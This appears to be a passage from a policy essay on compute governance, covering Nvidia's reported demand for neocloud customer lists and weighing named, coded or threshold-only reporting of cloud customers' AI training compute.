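In late November 2026, Nvidia was reported to be asking for the information that coded reporting would keep from governments. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a report by The Information, neoclouds must now give Nvidia a list of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so it isn't clear whether the lists include every small customer or only the main ones.

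Nvidia has commercial reasons for wanting the names of a neocloud's customers, which help it judge whether the neocloud has real demand for the chips it orders. According to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, chief executive Jensen Huang has always watched closely how the company divides chips among its cloud customers, and this will matter more if there is a glut next year.

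The new export rule gives it a legal reason as well. Nvidia had already said it would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their capacity to Chinese firms. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that some sellers have since gone further and will not supply a neocloud if any of its capacity goes to Chinese firms. A seller can't enforce that policy without knowing who the small customers are.

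Nvidia has also checked who uses its chips. It cut its list of authorized customers in Asia by more than half after visiting data centers, verifying contracts and interviewing end users, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring program to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

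Nvidia holds this information and has a commercial interest in it, since it invests in AI companies and trains large models itself. In 2022 it asked Amazon and other cloud providers to lease it servers in their data centers so that it could rent them to AI developers directly, as Gardizy and Holmes reported for The Information. Some of those developers were among the cloud providers' biggest customers. A list of who needs how many chips would help anyone who wanted to approach those customers directly again.

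The requirement covers neoclouds, so the customers it exposes are mostly those that a code would protect best. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not neoclouds, and the report does not mention them. Nvidia's lists would help a reader identify customers in coded reports. In the 2,000-customer example, a startup shares its cell with several others, and outsiders don't know how many chips it rents. Anyone with the lists would know its name and roughly how many chips it wanted. If the coded record gave an exact number of chips, that might be enough to identify the startup. Reporting a broad size band instead would still give some protection.

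Keeping customers' names from the government gives them limited protection, because an agency could demand the names from Nvidia under a legal order. It still helps, since Nvidia can refuse to supply chips but can't fine a company, prosecute it or release its records under a freedom-of-information law. Agencies also have to give a reason for a legal order, which discourages casual searches. It also keeps more detailed information private, because Nvidia's lists show what customers say they need, while a provider's report would show what they used and when. However, a startup that cares mainly about competitors might reasonably worry more about Nvidia's file than about the government's.

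### Three ways to set the rules

A government could identify frontier-scale customers by name and smaller ones by code, treat all customers alike, or require reports only on frontier-scale customers.

The case for recording frontier developers by name and smaller customers by code is that a code hides little about a frontier developer, and the authority needs the name to ask questions after an alarming report. Coded records of smaller customers would let officials study how compute use is changing without building a file on thousands of named companies. They could ask for a name if a customer approached the threshold.

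The boundary between the two levels is a weak point. Suppose customer K-902 grows every quarter, then disappears from the coded file just as a hypothetical developer, Birch AI, first appears in the named one. Anyone with both files can attach Birch's name to all of K-902's earlier reports. Removing the frontier developers also leaves the next-largest firms as the most conspicuous in the coded file. An authority using this system should give less detail about the largest coded customers than about the rest, starting with their region.

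Rules can be lighter for small customers without using codes. The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier US export rule, let buyers of limited amounts of computing power certify their orders instead of applying for a license, and required advance notice to the government for shipments of 3,200,000 units of processing performance or more, according to JD Supra. That threshold is only about 200 H100s. Buyers of smaller shipments had less paperwork but still had to identify themselves. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

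One advantage of requiring names for all customers is that nobody can avoid the rule by staying small. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim describe how people responded by splitting larger sums across accounts and days. A developer could similarly split a training run among several cloud accounts to stay in the coded group. If every record had a name, the authority could add up each customer's use.

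Recording every customer's name would be expensive and intrusive for the benefit it brings. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Compute providers have far fewer customers than banks, but most of the records would still describe startups and universities that pose no frontier-scale risk, and a thief could get all the names at once. Replacing every name with a code would reduce that danger, but the authority would then lack the names of the firms it most needs to contact.

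Providers can also detect splitting without a file on every customer. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both of their customer lists without revealing the rest. A startup that rents from only one provider would stay hidden from the others. Anthropic would often appear in the matches, but its providers already know it as a customer.

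The best argument for requiring no reports below the threshold is that nobody can steal or misuse records the authority doesn't have. Providers would keep the records and watch for customers approaching the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of it, which would give the provider time to check a customer before a report was due. Officials could still get an individual record with a legal order, and could ask providers for totals to see how the market was developing.

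The drawback is that officials would see little of what happens below the threshold. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some specialized models raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing massive amounts of compute. A coded usage report would be a poor way to find such a model because the rental would look like thousands of other ordinary ones.

If the goal is to find frontier training runs, the best choice seems to be requiring reports with customers' names above a compute threshold and no reports below it. This protects small customers better than any code would, and it avoids promising the largest customers anonymity they can't have. A government that also wants to track smaller developers individually has a reason to add coded reports, but it should first say how it would use them. For developers in between, the threshold matters more than the choice of code. With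 a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the authority would have their names, while at 10^26 most of them would not have to report at all.
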